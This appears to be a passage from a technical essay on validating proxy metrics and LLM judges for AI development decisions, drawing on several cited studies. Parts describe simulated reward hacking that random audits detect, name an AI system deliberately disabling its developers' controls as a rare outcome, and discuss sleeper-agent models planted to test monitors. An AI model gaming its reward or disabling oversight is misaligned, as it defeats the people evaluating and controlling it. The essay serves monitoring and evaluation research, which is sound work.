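Within each trial, the change affects satisfaction only through the score, as Prentice's criterion requires. But changes that raise the score by 2 are as likely to do harm as those that raise it by 1, so a score gain doesn't help decide which changes to release.

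Conversely, Prentice's criterion can fail even when the score is an ideal guide to which changes to release. Suppose every change has the same effect on satisfaction as on the score, so the score gain predicts the benefit perfectly. Suppose also that each user's score and satisfaction vary randomly and independently of each other. If a change raises both by 2, users of the new version are still 2 points more satisfied on average than users of the old version with the same score, so the criterion fails.

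### How noise hides a relationship

Both tests only estimate the true effect of a change, because the offline test uses a limited number of prompts and the live test uses a limited number of users. The noise in these estimates makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is.

In Schultzberg's example, the true effects of different changes on the test score have a variance of 4, and noise adds a variance of 1. The real share of the observed variance is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem the chatbot resolves. Here the true effects and the noise both have a variance of 0.09, so the real share is 0.5. If the squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, the squared correlation between the observed effects will be about

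$$0.8\times0.5\times0.6=0.24$$

A team that used the raw figures would conclude that the score explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes when it explains 60 per cent. The team can correct this by estimating the noise in each measurement and subtracting its variance before calculating the correlation.

This correction removes most of the bias but leaves considerable uncertainty. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 past changes in which the noise was as large as the real variation. When the true squared correlation was 0.5, the raw estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by only 0.03 on average, but its typical error was still 0.17.

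### A rule for releasing, rejecting or testing a change

Let $X$ be the measured effect of a new change on the score, $\tau_Y$ its unknown effect on the outcome, and $\alpha$ the risk of a mistake that the team will accept. Schultzberg's rule is:

- release the change without a live test if $P(\tau_Y\le 0\mid X)\le\alpha$
- reject it without a live test if $P(\tau_Y>0\mid X)\le\alpha$
- otherwise run a live test

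The team estimates these probabilities from its record of past changes. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, which gives a simple threshold for each decision. In his example, a gain of 3 points on the test predicts that the chatbot will resolve about 0.28 percentage points more problems, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The risk of no benefit is just under 10 per cent. Under the rule, with $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, the team releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points and rejects those that lose at least 3.02.

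| Share of outcome variation the score explains | Gain needed for release | Released | Rejected | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 60% | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 90% | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even if the score is an excellent predictor, more than half the changes still need a live test. Most changes have small effects, and a small gain in the score is weak evidence of whether the outcome will improve or worsen.

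These figures also assume that the team knows the true relationship between score and outcome. When Schultzberg estimated that relationship from simulated records of 100 past changes and aimed for a risk of 5 per cent, a fifth of the resulting rules exceeded that risk. With 400 past changes, 6 per cent of the rules did.

### Why the rule needs random audits

Once the rule is in use, the team runs live tests only on changes with middling scores. It releases or rejects the rest without learning their outcomes, so it may not notice if large score gains stop benefiting users.

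Schultzberg simulated this kind of reward hacking. From a certain point on, changes that raised the score a lot became harmful. The rule was supposed to keep the share of released changes with no benefit below 10 per cent, but the share rose to 31 per cent. Monitoring the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of simulations. In another version, the team also ran live tests on a random 40 per cent of the changes that the rule would otherwise have released untested. These audits detected the problem in 96 per cent of simulations, typically after three or four rounds of 150 proposed changes. The sample has to be random because a team choosing by hand might miss the affected changes.

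Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. After correction for noise, the ratings explained only 2.3 per cent of the variation in effects on clicks across 183 headline changes. To keep the risk at 10 per cent, the rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so all 183 changes went to a live test.

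This result is unsurprising, since a headline that withholds the point of a story may attract more clicks than a clear one. It shows that the rule can prevent reliance on a poor score, but because the rule released nothing, we can't tell whether it leads to good decisions when the score is useful.

### How a judge can reverse the sign of an effect

More data reduce random noise, but they don't correct for a judge that is less accurate on one version of a system than on the other. Suppose a developer raises a chatbot's share of good answers from 55 to 60 per cent. The judge passes 10 per cent of bad answers from either version, but it passes a smaller share of good answers from the new one, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar.

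| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are good | 55% | 60% |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 90% | 80% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 10% | 10% |
| Calculation | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 | 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 |
| Measured pass rate | 54% | 52% |

The chatbot has improved by 5 points, but its score from the judge has fallen by 2. If the judge had recognised 90 per cent of good answers from both versions, the measured rate would have risen from 54 to 58 per cent. A judge that is equally inaccurate on both versions therefore only shrinks the measured effect, but one whose accuracy differs between versions can reverse it.

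In Schultzberg's example, the judge is only 3 points worse at recognising good answers from the new version, yet this makes a true gain of 2 points appear as a loss of 0.25 points. Running more prompts would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. One known cause of such differences in the judge's accuracy is that language models tend to favour their own writing, so the risk is greatest when a change replaces one model with another.

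The remedy is to have people label answers from both versions and measure the judge's accuracy on each. About 100 good answers from each version are enough to detect a 10-point difference at two standard errors. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 900.

### Applying the method to parts

When testing a component metric, each variant of the part serves as an intervention. To find out whether a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality, a developer can build many reward models, score them all, train a policy with each one and compare the policies. RewardBench 2 did this with 113 reward models for best-of-N selection and 17 for PPO.

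Every variant must be tested with the same use and the same amount of optimisation as in the decision that the metric will guide. A relationship found with best-of-16 selection may not hold in a long PPO run, as the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2 showed. The relationship can also change when the rest of the system changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report that effects on the time before the disease got worse explained 98 per cent of the variation in effects on survival in older trials. In a later and larger set of trials, the figure was 46 per cent. One likely reason is that patients whose disease got worse could by then receive other effective treatments. A reward model's accuracy might likewise matter less if a developer added a later training stage that corrected its mistakes.

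The variants should also resemble the ones the developer will have to choose between. Schultzberg gives an example with two groups of changes where the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. One group has higher scores and better outcomes on average, so combining the groups produces a squared correlation of 0.81. The 17 reward models trained with PPO had a similar problem, because three deliberately bad ones produced the positive correlation. The correlation should also exclude random baselines, such as SAEs with frozen parts, because they would make the score look better at separating serious candidates than it is.

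Developers may already have records of parts they trained and the systems they built with them. These records take little work to use, but they usually leave out parts that scored too badly for anyone to try. Schultzberg found that this kind of selection can make a relationship look either stronger or weaker than it is. In one example, the noise correction subtracted more variation than the selected record contained, and the estimated squared correlation was 1 when the true value was 0.6. A developer who knows the old cut-off can correct for the selection statistically. For future records, the developer can also build systems with a few randomly chosen low-scoring parts and measure the outcome.

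The errors in the score should also be uncorrelated with the errors in the outcome. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated squared correlation from about 0.6 to 0.86. Using the same language model to produce both measurements, as in the study of cultural awareness, could have a similar effect.

### Calibrating a judge on a small sample

A team without a long record of past changes can instead obtain trusted labels for a small sample of each new policy's answers. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use such labels to correct a cheap judge. They fit a function $f$ that turns the judge's score $S$ for an answer, along with the answer's length, into a prediction of the trusted label $Y$. The estimated quality of a policy is then

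$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(S_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(Y_j-f(S_j)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction for all $n$ answers. The second is the average error on the $m$ answers that have trusted labels, with each prediction made by a version of $f$ that wasn't fitted to that answer. A large average error is also a sign that a function fitted to one policy's answers doesn't suit another's. This can happen even with the same prompts, because a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates.

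Landesberg and Narayan tested the method with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. With trusted labels for 5 per cent of the answers, it ranked pairs of policies correctly 99 per cent of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. In 50 repetitions, the method's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, while those based on raw judge scores never did.

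The warning worked in the one case designed to trigger it. The function fitted to the original policy remained accurate for three of the other four policies but overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful policy probably also made the ranking task easier, since it appears in four of the ten possible pairs.

The method requires fresh answers from every policy. Landesberg and Narayan also tried to save money by reweighting old answers from the original policy to represent the new ones. This ranked pairs correctly only 47 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, because the original policy had rarely produced the kinds of answers the new policies produced.

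Correcting a policy's average score is much easier than making a judge better at choosing between answers. In Landesberg's study of best-of-N selection, calibration hardly improved the judge's choices. An average error of zero can also result from opposite errors that cancel out, such as overrating medical answers and underrating legal ones. When more detail matters, Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the error separately at different levels of predicted quality.

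Their trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either measures what people want. An audit using the gold judge's labels would have missed the reward hacking in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment. For a safety decision, the labels need to come from people or observed results.

### What a score adds to what is already known

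A score can predict the outcome and still be useless if cheaper information predicts it equally well. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested this for *process scores*, which grade how an AI agent went about a task. Someone evaluating an agent usually knows already whether its work passed a basic check and how much computation it used. Yan and colleagues therefore measured

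$$\Delta=m(E\mid T,C,S)-m(E\mid T,C)$$

where $E$ is the later outcome, $T$ the result of the basic check, $C$ the cost and $S$ the process score. The function $m$ measures how well the information after the bar predicts $E$. They used AUC.

Agents based on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters made 1,255 attempts to write software tests for 158 known bugs. The basic check was whether a test ran and failed on the faulty code. The later outcome also required the test to pass once the real fix was in place, give the same result when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Neither the agents nor the judges saw the fix or these results. Of the 722 tests that passed the basic check, only 29 per cent met the stricter standard, so there was still a lot for a process score to predict.

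| Judge | AUC from the process score alone | Gain over basic check and cost | Gain after also counting the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.700 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.728 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

All five judges predicted the outcome better than chance, but only the largest clearly improved on the information already available. Its gain of 0.050 had a 95 per cent interval from 0.013 to 0.095. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran a test, accounted for more than half of this gain. The remaining 0.020 could be due to chance.

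Allowing the 14-billion-parameter judge to reason raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.700 but did not increase what it added beyond the basic check and the cost. Someone choosing between the two versions by AUC would have paid for the reasoning without improving on that contribution.

Yan and colleagues also gave the largest judge the result of the basic check. The judge's AUC on the same attempts rose by 0.103, more than any gain in the table. A team that already had the result would learn little from this improvement, because the judge's scores partly repeated it. Published process scores are therefore hard to interpret unless their developers report what information they gave the judge.

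The judges and agents were all fairly small models from one family, and the gain was largest for the biggest judge, so stronger judges may well add more. The test applies to any component metric. For example, a reward model benchmark should improve on the prediction from a quick best-of-N trial with the actual policy.

### Cost, small samples and outcomes that nobody can observe

Validating a component metric requires carrying every variant through to the outcome, which is the work the metric is meant to avoid. This can still be worthwhile if the developer reuses the result. Suppose validating a benchmark takes 60 training runs, and the benchmark then lets the developer train 3 finalists instead of 20 candidates. Each decision saves 17 runs, so by the fourth decision the developer has saved more runs than the validation used. By then, however, the developer may have moved to a new base model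 or training method, and the benchmark may no longer predict the outcome.

Smaller policies and shorter training runs take less compute, but their results are also proxies, in this case for the results of full-size runs. A developer would need at least a few full-size runs to check that the small ones rank the variants correctly. The developer would also need to repeat some runs with different random seeds to estimate the noise. Without that estimate, they couldn't tell whether a weak relationship between the part's score and the outcome is real or just due to poor outcome measurements.

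A correlation estimated from few variants has a wide margin of error. If a study of 17 variants finds a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.79, so the metric could be nearly useless or a very good predictor. With 113 variants, the interval is 0.35 to 0.63. Both calculations treat the variants as independent, but reward models that share a base model or training data provide less information than their number suggests.

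Testing is even harder when the outcome is rare. If a system does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, and many more to tell whether one variant does it less often than another. It would be unacceptable to wait for some outcomes, such as an AI system deliberately disabling its developers' controls. Without recorded outcomes, no statistical method can establish how well a score predicts them.

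Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave, as with sleeper agents, as a substitute for cases that arise in ordinary training, and check whether a probe or monitor detects them. They know the outcome in these cases and can make many variants. But a good result shows only that the score works for planted misbehaviour, and misbehaviour that arises in ordinary training may look different inside the model.

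A measure that predicts the outcome of one medical treatment can fail to predict the outcome of another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths, which made cholesterol look like a dependable surrogate. Baker and Kramer recount that combined hormone replacement therapy also lowered cholesterol, and many people expected it to protect women's hearts. A randomised trial found that it increased heart disease.
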